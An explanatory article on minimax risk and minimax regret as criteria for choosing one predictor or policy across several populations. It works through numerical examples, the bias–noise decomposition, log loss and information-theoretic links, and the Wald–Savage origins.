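# Minimax regret and minimax risk: choosing one rule for several possible populations

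## Choosing one rule for several possible populations

Minimax risk and minimax regret are two criteria for choosing a single rule (a predictor, an estimate or a treatment policy) when the chooser does not know which of several populations it will be used on. Under minimax risk, the chooser takes the rule with the smallest average loss on its worst population. Minimax regret works the same way, but the chooser first subtracts from each average loss the lowest average loss that any rule could have reached on that population. Both criteria come from mid-twentieth-century statistical decision theory, and machine learning researchers now use them to train models that must work on more than one population.

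Suppose a health service wants a single model, for use at two hospitals, that predicts from a patient's record whether a transplanted kidney will fail within a year. One hospital takes mostly routine patients, whose records predict the outcome well. The other takes complicated patients, whose outcomes can differ widely even when their records are the same, so even the best possible model makes large errors there. If the service fits the model to all the records at once, the larger hospital will dominate the fit. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, warn that a model fitted to pooled data may do poorly on some of the populations in the pool. They apply minimax regret to transplant data from hundreds of centres.

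### The terms and the two formulas

A *population*, written P, is a probability distribution over cases, each with some inputs (such as a patient's record) and an outcome. When the data are labelled by source, as hospital records are, each source's population is a *group*. A *rule* f turns inputs into a prediction or a decision, and the *menu* F is the set of available rules, such as all linear models. The *loss* measures how bad one prediction was, often as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A rule's *expected loss*, or *risk*, on P is its average loss over all cases in P, written R_P(f). This is different from the patient's own risk.

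The *best achievable loss* on P, written R*_P, is the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve on P. The *regret* of f on P, also called excess risk, is R_P(f) − R*_P. A rule can have a high expected loss on P and zero regret if no other rule does better on P.

Let 𝒫 stand for the set of populations that the chooser considers possible. Minimax risk is then the problem

$$\min_{f \in F} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R_P(f)$$

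and minimax regret is the problem

$$\min_{f \in F} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \left[ R_P(f) - R^*_P \right].$$

In both formulas, the inner step finds the population on which a given rule does worst, and the outer step compares the rules by these worst-case values. Neither formula contains a probability for each population.

The names vary by field. In operations research and machine learning, the first problem is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), or group DRO when the populations are labelled groups. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, present both formulas side by side and call the second minimax regret optimization. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, use "maximum risk minimization" as a general term and treat regret as one of the risks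 it covers.

An invented example with two rules and two hospitals illustrates the procedure. The best achievable loss in each column is the lower of the two entries, because only these two rules are available.

| | Expected loss, hospital A | Expected loss, hospital B | Worst expected loss | Regret, hospital A | Regret, hospital B | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
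| Rule 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Best achievable | 0.10 | 0.20 | | | | |

For minimax risk, the chooser takes the larger expected loss in each row, 0.24 for Rule 1 and 0.20 for Rule 2, and picks Rule 2. For minimax regret, the chooser first subtracts 0.10 from the entries for hospital A and 0.20 from those for hospital B. The largest regret is then 0.04 for Rule 1 and 0.02 for Rule 2, so the chooser again picks Rule 2.

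Pooling the data can lead to a different choice. If hospital A supplies nine tenths of the patients, the pooled expected loss is 0.114 for Rule 1 and 0.128 for Rule 2, so pooling favours Rule 1, as it does whenever hospital A's share exceeds two thirds. The two minimax criteria do not depend on these shares, which is an advantage if the shares in the data are a poor guide to where the service will use the model, and a drawback if they are a good one.

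Minimax regret and minimax risk agree in this table, but they are certain to agree only when the best achievable loss is the same on every population. In that case, computing regret subtracts the same constant from every loss, which leaves the order of the rules unchanged. When the best achievable losses differ, the criteria can disagree but don't have to. Here those losses are 0.10 and 0.20, and the criteria still agree. Best achievable losses often differ in practice because outcomes contain noise that no rule can remove, and some populations have more of it than others.

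### Best among which rules?

The phrase "best achievable" can refer to either of two benchmarks. *Best in class* is the lowest expected loss among the rules on the menu. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest expected loss among all conceivable rules that use the same inputs. If the menu contains the best conceivable rule for each population, the two benchmarks are equal. If the menu holds only linear models and the true relationship is curved, the Bayes risk is lower, and the gap may be much larger for one population than for another.

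The choice of benchmark can change the decision. Suppose the lowest expected loss that any rule could reach, including those outside the menu, is 0.04 in hospital A and 0.19 in hospital B. Measured against these Bayes risks, Rule 1 has regrets of 0.06 and 0.05, while Rule 2 has regrets of 0.08 and 0.01. Rule 1 now has the smaller worst regret, although the menu, its rules' expected losses and the minimax-risk choice are unchanged.

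Agarwal and Zhang measure regret against the best model in the class and allow for a class that lacks the best conceivable model. Freni and colleagues and Mo and colleagues also measure regret against the best model in the class. However, Mo and colleagues call the lowest risk in the class the "Bayes risk", a term that Agarwal and Zhang reserve for the risk of the best conceivable model. Readers therefore have to check how each paper defines the term.

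The benchmark class can differ from the menu of rules available to the learner. *Multi-group learning*, a branch of learning theory in which the groups are subsets of the inputs, provides examples. In *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026), the learner competes with a fixed benchmark class on every group but may output a predictor from outside that class, even a randomised one, so regret can be negative on some groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) likewise uses the best comparator for each group, but its main measure multiplies each group's regret by the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population and has an average regret of 0.10 per member therefore has a weighted regret of only 0.002. Getting a guarantee per member requires dividing by the share again, which makes the guarantee weaker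 for small groups.

The chooser rarely knows any of these benchmarks and has to estimate them. For example, Mo and colleagues first fit a separate model within each group and use its average loss as that group's benchmark.

### Which populations count as possible

Both criteria also depend on the set 𝒫. Adding a population to 𝒫 can raise a rule's worst-case risk or regret but cannot lower it, so a larger set leads to a more cautious choice.

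The simplest set of possible populations is a list of labelled groups. Freni and colleagues call these groups environments, and they can be subpopulations, experimental conditions or time periods. A larger set adds all *mixtures* of the groups, such as a new hospital where 30 per cent of patients are like those of hospital A and 70 per cent are like those of hospital B.

A third kind of set needs no labels. It contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, and the chooser decides how to measure that distance and how large it can be. DRO usually uses this kind of set, with expected loss as the objective. *Beyond IID* (2022), a study of decisions based on past data, uses a set of this kind around the historical distribution but makes regret the objective. Agarwal and Zhang describe their set through weights, so each possible population is the training population with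 some cases counted more heavily and others less. For example, the weight of older patients might be doubled. If the weights depend only on the inputs, the mix of patients changes but the relation between record and outcome stays the same, which is called covariate shift.

Adding mixtures of the groups to the list of possible populations never makes a fixed rule's worst case worse. For expected loss, this is because the rule's expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average of its expected losses on the groups, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

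The argument for regret needs one more step, which Freni and colleagues prove. The benchmark for a mixture is the loss of the best single rule for all its cases, whereas each group's own benchmark comes from the rule that suits that group best. The lowest achievable loss on the mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the groups' lowest achievable losses. So a rule's regret on the mixture is at most the weighted average of its regrets in the groups, which cannot exceed the largest of them. In an equal mixture of hospitals A and B, Rule 1 has an expected loss of 0.17 and Rule 2 has an expected loss of 0.16. Rule 1's regret on the mixture is thus 0.01, although its regrets in the two hospitals average 0.02.

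A chooser who worries about unknown blends of known groups therefore only needs to check the groups themselves. This check does not cover populations that are not blends of the known groups. Mo and colleagues treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger family and derive a bound on the worst regret over the whole family, including unseen populations, provided that the observed groups approximate the unseen ones. This condition is plausible with hundreds of transplant centres but much less so with two hospitals.

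### Other quantities called regret

In online learning, an algorithm makes a long series of decisions, and its *cumulative regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. The regret in the formulas above is defined for one finished rule on one population, with no sum over successive decisions. Both meanings can appear in the same paper. For example, Agarwal and Zhang compute their rule by setting up a game between two players, one of whom follows a "no-regret" strategy from online learning. Cumulative regret is a property of the method they use to compute the rule and isn't part of the criterion for choosing it.

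A more closely related quantity is *ex post* regret, which compares a decision with the best one for the outcome that actually occurred. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) studies this quantity and contrasts it with *ex ante* regret, the expected loss of a decision minus the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows the distribution. Minimax regret, as used here, is ex ante. For example, suppose a fair coin is scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The forecast 0.5 has an expected squared loss of 0.25, and no forecast made before the toss does better, so its ex ante regret is zero. Its expected ex post regret is 0.25, because ex post regret includes the loss caused by the randomness of the toss, which someone who knew the result would avoid.

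In minimax regret, regret is a quantity found by subtraction, so a health service can apply the method even if nobody feels regret. Regret as an emotion is a separate subject, in which psychologists and economists study how people expect to feel about a choice that turns out badly and how they make choices to avoid that feeling.

### Origins

Abraham Wald proposed the minimax principle for statistical problems in 1939 and recast such problems as a game against Nature in 1945 (Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). He set out the full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950), where he assumed that the statistician knows only a class of distributions that contains the true one. The risk of a procedure is its expected loss plus the expected cost of making observations, and a minimax solution makes the largest risk in the class as small as possible. Wald thought this "a reasonable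 solution" when no prior probabilities over the class exist or the experimenter does not know them.

The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and defined loss differently. According to Giocoli, Savage defined it as the most that any act could have earned in the true state of the world, minus what the chosen act earned. The minimax regret rule minimises the maximum of this difference. Savage adopted the word "regret" only in 1954, and then half-heartedly. In the review, he faulted Wald for not separating this loss from negative income, and called the minimax rule for negative income far too pessimistic.

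Minimax regret and minimax risk were easy to confuse in Wald's set-up, where a correct decision has zero loss. If every distribution has a correct decision and taking observations adds no loss, the best achievable risk is zero for every distribution and the two criteria coincide. The criteria can differ in prediction, where the loss compares a forecast with an outcome that varies from case to case. Even the best rule then has a positive expected loss, which may be larger on one population than on another.

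Machine learning researchers took up minimax risk before minimax regret. Freni and colleagues trace group DRO to papers from 2018 to 2020, and they credit Agarwal and Zhang with bringing regret into the DRO framework in 2022. Mo and colleagues observe that researchers in supervised learning had until then mostly used regret to evaluate trained models and had rarely minimised it in training. The running time of Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm is proportional to the number of populations. They left open whether a faster method exists, and *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports progress on that question. Freni and colleagues have since adapted random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, so that they can be trained under either criterion.

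## How expected loss splits into bias and noise

Under squared error, a rule's expected loss on a population is the sum of two terms. The *bias term* grows as the rule's predictions move away from the best predictions for that population. The *noise term* comes from the variation of outcomes around those best predictions and is the same for every rule. Minimax regret subtracts the noise term and minimax risk leaves it in, so the two criteria can disagree when some populations are noisier than others.

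### The split for squared error

Let m_P(x) be the average outcome in population P among cases with inputs x. If the outcome y is 1 when a transplanted kidney fails and 0 when it survives, m_P(x) is the share of patients with record x whose kidney fails. A rule f predicts f(x), and its error on one case is

$$y - f(x) = [\,y - m_P(x)\,] + [\,m_P(x) - f(x)\,].$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squared brackets plus twice their product. Among cases with the same inputs, the second bracket is a constant and the first averages zero, so their product averages zero too. Averaging over the whole population then leaves

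$$R_P(f) = E_P\big[(f(x) - m_P(x))^2\big] + E_P\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the bias term and the second is the noise term. "Bias" here does not mean unfair treatment of a social group or the average error of an estimator over repeated samples.

The rule f appears only in the bias term. Predicting m_P(x) for every case makes that term zero, so the noise term equals the Bayes risk. For a yes-or-no outcome with chance p, the variance is p(1 − p). The noise term is therefore 0.09 for a hospital where every patient has a 10 per cent chance of failure, and 0.25 for one where every patient has a 50 per cent chance. The best possible model for the second hospital has almost three times the expected loss of the best possible model for the first.

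The noise term is the loss that no rule can remove with the inputs at hand, so it also depends on what the hospital records. Suppose half of all patients carry an antibody, and kidneys fail in 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of the others. A hospital that tests for the antibody has a noise term of 0.09. A hospital with the same kind of patients but no test can only give every patient a 50 per cent chance of kidney failure, and its noise term is 0.25. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) proves this more generally. If two groups describe the same population and one records all of the other's tests plus some more, the group with more tests has a best achievable loss no higher than the other's, as long as its models can ignore the extra tests.

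If the menu contains m_P, the lowest achievable loss on P is the noise term, so regret equals the bias term. If the menu lacks m_P, regret against the best rule on the menu is the rule's bias term minus the smallest bias term on the menu. The noise cancels in both cases. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* uses this to argue for minimax regret. On a single population, a learner who minimises squared error also minimises the distance to m_P, because the noise term is constant. With several populations, each has its own noise term, so the rule with the smallest worst-case loss may not have the smallest worst-case distance.

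### Linear rules

Mo and colleagues apply the same split to linear regression. A linear rule with coefficients θ predicts x′θ. For population k, let β_k be the least-squares coefficients, Σ_k the matrix of average products of the inputs, and σ_k² the expected loss that remains when θ = β_k. Then

$$R_k(\theta) = (\theta - \beta_k)'\,\Sigma_k\,(\theta - \beta_k) + \sigma_k^2.$$

The cross term vanishes here because least squares leaves errors whose product with each input averages to zero. Mo and colleagues do not assume that the true relationship is linear. If it is curved, σ_k² contains both the noise and the part of the bias that no linear rule can remove. When the benchmark is the best linear rule, regret leaves out both. This can hide a problem that the chooser could fix, since a richer menu would reduce that bias but not the noise.

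After subtracting σ_k², the regret still depends on Σ_k, so the same error in θ can produce different regret in different populations. With one input, the regret is the squared distance between θ and β_k multiplied by the average squared input. Take two populations whose best coefficients are 0 and 1. If the average squared input is 1 in both, minimax regret gives θ = 1/2. If it is 4 in the second, the regrets are θ² and 4(1 − θ)², and minimax regret gives θ = 2/3, where they are equal. The solution moves closer to the second population's coefficient because an error of the same size produces four times as much regret there.

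### Where the noise term matters

Let B_k(f) be the bias term of rule f on population k, and let N_k be the noise term. Suppose that the menu contains the best rule for each population. Minimax risk minimises the largest value of B_k(f) + N_k, and minimax regret minimises the largest value of B_k(f). If N_k is the same for every population, the best achievable losses are equal and the criteria agree. If N_k varies, it can change which population is worst for a given rule, so the two criteria can choose different rules.

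An average with fixed weights behaves differently. If population k has weight w_k, the average loss is

$$\sum_k w_k \big[B_k(f) + N_k\big] = \sum_k w_k B_k(f) + \sum_k w_k N_k,$$

and the last sum does not depend on f. A chooser who pools the data and minimises average loss therefore aims at the same rule however noisy each population is. In a finite sample, noise makes the estimate of that rule less precise, but it does not change the target. The trouble with noise comes from combining a raw loss with a maximum, and replacing either of them removes it.

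### A constant and a fair coin

Agarwal and Zhang use an example that can be worked by hand to prove that minimax risk can lead to a large regret. There are no inputs, and the task is to estimate the mean of a population under squared error. In the first population, every outcome is 0.1. In the second, the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only estimates allowed are 0.3 and 0.6.

On the constant population, the estimate 0.3 has a loss of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 and the estimate 0.6 has a loss of (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. The coin has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so the expected loss on it is 0.25 + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.29 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.25 + (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.26 for the estimate 0.6.

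| Estimate | Expected loss, constant | Expected loss, coin | Worst expected loss | Regret, constant | Regret, coin | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Minimax risk picks 0.6 because its largest expected loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Minimax regret picks 0.3 because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the expected loss by 0.03 on the coin and raises it by 0.21 on the constant.

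Minimax risk picks 0.6 because of the coin's noise. If we replaced the coin with a second constant at 0.5, the means would be the same, but the losses for that population would fall to 0.04 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.01 for the estimate 0.6. The worst expected losses would then be 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.25 for 0.6, so minimax risk would pick 0.3, as minimax regret does.

Agarwal and Zhang say the subtraction removes the coin's noise level of 0.25, but their benchmark is the best estimate on the menu, so the amounts subtracted are 0.26 for the coin and 0.04 for the constant. Subtracting the Bayes risks, 0.25 and 0, gives worst regrets of 0.04 and 0.25 and leads to the same choice. Minimax risk and minimax regret still choose different estimates if the chooser may use any number between 0 and 1. Minimax risk then picks 0.5, with a worst regret of 0.16, and minimax regret picks 0.3, with a worst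 regret of 0.04.

The proposition shows that such pairs of populations exist, but not how common they are. Agarwal and Zhang note that the minimax-regret rule need not be better on every population. On the coin, for example, 0.6 is the better estimate.

### Raising the noise in one population

A second invented example shows how the disagreement grows. There is one input x with mean 0 and variance 1, and a rule predicts θx. In population A the outcome is always 0, so the best coefficient is 0 and there is no noise. In population B the outcome is x plus independent noise with variance v, so the best coefficient is 1. The expected losses are

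$$R_A(\theta) = \theta^2, \qquad R_B(\theta) = (1-\theta)^2 + v.$$

As θ rises from 0 to 1, the loss on A rises and the loss on B falls. When v ≤ 1, the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, so minimax risk gives θ = (1 + v)/2. When v > 1, B has the larger loss even at θ = 1, and raising θ further would increase both losses, so minimax risk gives θ = 1. The regrets on A and B are θ² and (1 − θ)², which do not depend on v, so minimax regret always gives θ = 1/2.

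| Extra noise v | Minimax-risk θ | Its worst expected loss | Its worst regret | Minimax-regret θ | Its worst expected loss | Its worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

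At v = 0.5, the minimax-risk rule has a worst expected loss of 0.5625, compared with 0.75 for the minimax-regret rule. Its worst regret is also 0.5625, compared with 0.25 for the minimax-regret rule. For v up to 1, using the minimax-risk rule instead of the minimax-regret rule lowers the worst expected loss by v/2 − v²/4 and raises the worst regret by v/2 + v²/4. When the difference in noise is small, both amounts are small and nearly equal. At v = 1, the reduction in worst expected loss is 0.25 and the increase in worst regret is 0.75, and both stay the same for larger v.

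Whether a difference in noise is large depends on the squared distance between the best coefficients, which is 1 here. If the best coefficients were 0 and 0.1, a noise difference of 0.01 would be enough to move θ all the way to 0.1.

Noise changes the minimax-risk rule here in the same way as a change in the mix of training data would. Least squares on pooled data gives θ = λ when a share λ of the cases come from B, so the minimax-risk rule at v = 0.5 is the rule least squares gives when 75 per cent of the cases come from B. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove a general version of this correspondence. They subtract a constant r_k from the loss on each population before taking the maximum. When the losses are convex in the coefficients, as they are here, the minimax solution for any choice of constants also minimises some weighted average of the losses, and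 any minimiser of a weighted average is a minimax solution for some choice of constants. For deep learning models, whose losses are not convex, the first result is weaker, because a minimax solution is then only a point where the weighted average loss is flat, which may not be a minimum.

In the example, subtracting r from the loss on B gives θ = (1 + v − r)/2 whenever this lies between 0 and 1. Minimax risk sets r = 0 and minimax regret sets r = v. Choosing to subtract nothing therefore still means choosing a weighting of the populations, which the noise levels determine.

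Noise also affects what each criterion guarantees about new populations. Assume the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and a new hospital's best predictions are a weighted average of those at the known hospitals. Freni and colleagues prove that a rule's regret at the new hospital cannot exceed its worst regret at the known ones, provided that the menu contains all such averages. The corresponding statement for expected loss can fail unless the noise is the same everywhere. For example, on a third population with best coefficient 0.5 and noise variance 3, the rule θ = 1/2 has zero regret but an expected loss of 3, far above its losses on A and B. This cannot happen if the new population is a mixture of patients from the known hospitals, because those patients determine its noise, whereas averaging only the best predictions leaves the noise unrestricted.

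### When the noisiest population decides the rule

From v = 1 onwards, population A has no influence on the minimax-risk rule. Mo and colleagues give the general condition for linear regression. Population k takes over if

$$\sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \max_{l \neq k}\; \big[(\beta_k - \beta_l)'\,\Sigma_l\,(\beta_k - \beta_l) + \sigma_l^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is the largest expected loss that β_k, the best rule for population k, has on any other population. If this is no larger than σ_k², then population k has the highest loss even under its own best rule. Any other rule would have a higher loss on that population, so minimax risk picks β_k. The same argument holds beyond linear regression, for any loss and any menu on which population k has a single best rule.

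Mo and colleagues state the condition with a maximum in their text but with a minimum in their table comparing the methods. The minimum is a slip, and it matters once there are three populations. Suppose the best coefficients are 0, 0.5 and 3, the input has variance 1, and only the first population has noise, also with variance 1. The rule θ = 0 has losses of 0.25 and 9 on the other two populations. The smaller loss is below the first population's noise variance, so the table's condition would select that population's best rule, θ = 0. But the worst loss of θ = 0 is 9, while the minimax-risk rule, θ = 4/3, has a worst loss of about 2.78.

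Słowik and Bottou describe how a takeover could happen in practice. If one population's data come from bad cameras, its loss will be higher than the others' whatever the model does, and minimax risk will in effect optimise for that population alone. They warn that this brings small gains there and a "massive performance degradation" everywhere else. In the example with populations A and B, the warning is accurate close to the takeover and less accurate before it. Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss on B by 0.09 and raises the loss on A by 0.11, so the two changes are nearly equal. Moving θ from 0.9 to 1 lowers the loss on B by only 0.01 and raises the loss on A by 0.19. Słowik and Bottou regard better data collection as the ideal remedy, and it would reduce the noise term itself.

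Noise can also do harm without a takeover. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) considers unlabelled populations within a given distance of the training data. It proves that the regret of the minimax-risk solution can exceed the best possible worst-case regret by a factor that depends on the dimension of the problem. The proof spreads independent noise over many outcome variables. This noise adds only a constant to the expected loss on the target population, so it cancels from the regret. But it still affects the minimax-risk solution, which then puts an inflated coefficient on one of the inputs.

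In the linear setting, no single population can determine the minimax-regret rule by itself unless all the populations have the same best coefficients. Mo and colleagues show this geometrically. If Σ_k is the same for every population, the minimax-regret rule is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the β_k. Only the populations on its surface determine the rule. With 99 hospitals at coefficient 0 and one at coefficient 1, the rule is still θ = 1/2. Minimax regret is insensitive to noise but quite sensitive to one population with unusual best predictions. Minimax risk shares this sensitivity, since it gives the same θ when the noise is equal across populations.

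### Log loss

The split is not peculiar to squared error. When a rule predicts probabilities, a common measure is the *log loss*, which is −log₂ q(y) if the rule gave probability q(y) to the outcome that occurred. The unit is the bit. An outcome with a forecast probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a forecast probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. For a population with true probabilities p(y), adding and subtracting log₂ p(y) gives

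$$E_P[-\log_2 q(y)] = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The *entropy* is the noise term and depends only on the population. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* takes the place of the bias term. It is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. If the menu contains the true probabilities, regret equals the divergence.

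Consider two coins whose chances of heads are 0.5 and 0.1. Their entropies are 1 bit and 0.469 bits. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of exactly 1 bit on either coin. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss on the fair coin, so the fair coin determines the minimax-risk forecast, which is 0.5. Its regret is zero on the fair coin and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits on the other. The minimax-regret forecast is about 0.285, where the two divergences are equal. Its regret is 0.148 bits on each coin, and its expected losses are 1.148 and 0.617 bits. Compared with this forecast, the minimax-risk forecast loses 0.148 bits less on the fair coin and 0.383 bits more on the other.

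The same problem arises in language modelling, where text on some topics is harder to predict than text on others. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) sorts sentences into topics and uses the divergence as the loss, so that a topic does not count as the worst merely because its text is unpredictable. Each topic's entropy is unknown, so the method estimates it from the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one.

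### Maximum entropy and channel capacity

For log loss, each criterion has a counterpart in information theory. Under the maximum-entropy principle, someone who knows only that the true distribution lies in some set should act on the member with the highest entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that, under general conditions, this distribution is also the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected log loss. The set must be closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. Mixtures of the two coins above have chances of heads between 0.1 and 0.5. The chance with the highest entropy is 0.5, which is also the minimax-risk forecast. Flemming Topsøe had described this connection more than twenty years earlier, and Grünwald and Dawid extend it to other losses by replacing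 entropy with the lowest expected loss that any act can achieve against the distribution. For squared error, this is the variance.

The minimax-risk rule is therefore the best rule for the hardest mixture, the one whose lowest achievable loss is highest. In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) prove a version of this result for group DRO with inputs. If the candidate rules include every bounded function, the solution is the best rule for the mixture with the highest Bayes risk. For log loss, this is the mixture with the greatest average entropy of the outcome given the inputs. For squared error, it is the mixture with the greatest average variance of the outcome given the inputs. Their training method searches for that mixture, then fits a model to it.

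The hardest mixture to predict is not always the noisiest single population. Coins with chances 0.1 and 0.8 have entropies of 0.469 and 0.722 bits, but a mixture with a chance of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. Minimax risk therefore predicts 0.5, which matches neither coin, and its worst regret is 0.531 bits. Minimax regret predicts about 0.438, and its worst regret is 0.398 bits. The criteria still disagree, but less sharply than for the first pair of coins.

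A mixture is hard to predict for two reasons. Its components are noisy, and they also disagree with one another. If population k has share λ_k in the mixture, these two parts add up:

$$R^*_{\text{mixture}} = \sum_k \lambda_k R^*_k + D(\lambda).$$

The sum is the average noise of the components, and D(λ) is the extra loss from having to use one rule for all of them. Minimax risk is found at the mixture that maximises the total of the two, and minimax regret at the mixture that maximises D(λ) alone. In the example with populations A and B, a share λ of B gives an average noise of λv and D(λ) = λ(1 − λ). The total is largest at λ = (1 + v)/2 and D(λ) at λ = 1/2, which are the two values of θ found above.

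Grünwald and Dawid obtain the second result from what they call the derived game, in which the loss of an act is its regret, and remark that regret is often a natural loss in statistical problems. For log loss, D(λ) is the *mutual information* between population and outcome, which is how much one outcome reveals, on average, about which population it came from. By the *redundancy–capacity theorem*, the smallest worst-case divergence equals the largest attainable mutual information. Information theorists call this largest value the capacity of a channel in which the sender picks the population and the receiver sees the outcome. For the coins with chances 0.5 and 0.1, the sender attains the capacity by picking the fair coin about 46 per cent of the time. One toss then carries 0.148 bits of information about the choice, which equals the worst regret of the forecast 0.285.

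In data compression, a forecast corresponds to a code that gives likely outcomes short codewords, and expected log loss is the average message length. Minimax risk chooses the code whose largest average length across the possible sources is smallest. Minimax regret instead minimizes the largest *redundancy*, which is the extra average length compared with a code made for the true source.

Neither theorem shows that one criterion is better. Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticise the maximum-entropy approach, and point out that all minimax methods have problems.

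### What "overfit" means here

Agarwal and Zhang call the effect of noise on minimax risk "noise overfitting", and *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* likewise describes minimax regret as a way to avoid overfitting to populations that are hard to learn. Usually, though, overfitting means that a model reproduces chance patterns in its training sample and then does worse on new cases from the same population. More data or a penalty on complicated models reduces that problem.

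The calculations above use the exact distributions, as if the chooser had infinite data, and the minimax-risk rule still favours the noisy population. When v is 1 or more, the rule uses θ = 1, which is the correct coefficient for B and would do equally well on new cases from B. If the rule has a fault, it is that it gives up accuracy on A to improve accuracy on B. More data of the same kind would only make the chooser more certain of θ = 1. To change the outcome, the chooser has to subtract something from the losses, change the weights or record inputs that make B less noisy.

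With a real sample, both kinds of overfitting can occur together. A flexible model may fit noise in the data from B while the criterion also gives B too much influence. Finite-sample guarantees address the first problem, but not the second if the criterion is worst-case expected loss. Whether the second is a problem depends on what the chooser cares about. For example, someone who has to bear the total loss on B may want θ = 1.

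### When one rule is best on every population

Noise creates a conflict only if no single rule is best for every population. Suppose some rule f* on the menu has the lowest expected loss on every population. This happens, for example, when the relation between record and outcome is the same at all hospitals, only the mix of patients differs, and the menu contains that relation. No other rule can then have a lower worst expected loss, so f* satisfies minimax risk. It also satisfies minimax regret, because its regret is zero on every population.

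A rule that is worse than f* in some population can tie with f* under minimax risk, but not under minimax regret. Suppose that one hospital treats only adults and has a noise term of 1, and another treats only children and has a noise term of 0.04. A rule that matches f* for adults but differs from it by 0.9 for every child has an expected loss of 1 at the first hospital and 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 at the second. Its worst expected loss is 1, the same as that of f*, so both rules are optimal under minimax risk, even though the error on children doesn't reduce the loss at either hospital.

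Freni and colleagues face this problem when they train random forests. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and makes one prediction in each. If a region contains no cases from the worst population, the criterion alone does not determine the prediction there, because the prediction can vary without affecting the maximum until another population becomes the worst. Their method starts from the ordinary random-forest prediction and so tends to stay close to it.

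Minimax regret can leave the same kind of slack when no rule is best everywhere. If a conflict between two populations makes 0.25 the lowest achievable worst regret, a third population can have any regret up to 0.25 without affecting the criterion. We can fix this under either criterion by minimising the worst value first, then breaking ties by the second worst, and so on. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* mentions an existing fairness definition that applies this ordering to the groups' errors. In the example with adults and children, the ordering would select f*, because f* lowers the quiet hospital's loss from 0.85 to 0.04 without raising the other loss.

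## The case for minimising the worst expected loss

The basic argument for minimax risk is that it picks the rule with the lowest guaranteed limit on expected loss. Let V be the smallest worst-case expected loss of any rule on the menu. The minimax-risk rule has an expected loss of at most V on every population in 𝒫. To rely on this limit, the chooser doesn't need to know which population will arise, how likely each one is or how well other rules would do on it.

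Minimax regret also limits the expected loss, but the limit differs by population. If a rule's worst regret is r, its expected loss on P is at most R*_P + r. This limit is highest for the noisiest population. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) explain in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that the guarantee is relative to an oracle that knows the true population. A hospital that must hire enough staff to handle a model's errors cannot plan with this limit unless it knows R*_P.

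Critics reply that when the worst population's loss is mostly noise, minimising the worst expected loss can add more loss on another population than it removes from the worst one. In the example of the constant and the coin, minimax risk lowered the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raised the loss on the constant by 0.21.

Choosing a rule by minimax risk instead of minimax regret lowers the loss on any one population by at most r, the worst regret of the minimax-regret rule. This is because the minimax-regret rule's loss on each population is at most r above the lowest loss that any available rule achieves there. This limit is a strong reply to the case for minimax risk when r is too small to matter to anyone. The reply may fail when even a small reduction in loss prevents serious harm, or when r is large, which happens when the populations need very different rules.

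### The game against Nature

Wald supported the minimax principle by comparing a statistical problem to a zero-sum game between Nature and the statistician. Nature chooses the population and the statistician chooses the rule, neither seeing the other's choice, and the statistician's expected loss is Nature's gain. Nature can also choose at random, which amounts to putting a prior probability on each population. The statistician's best response is then the *Bayes solution*, the rule with the lowest average loss under those probabilities.

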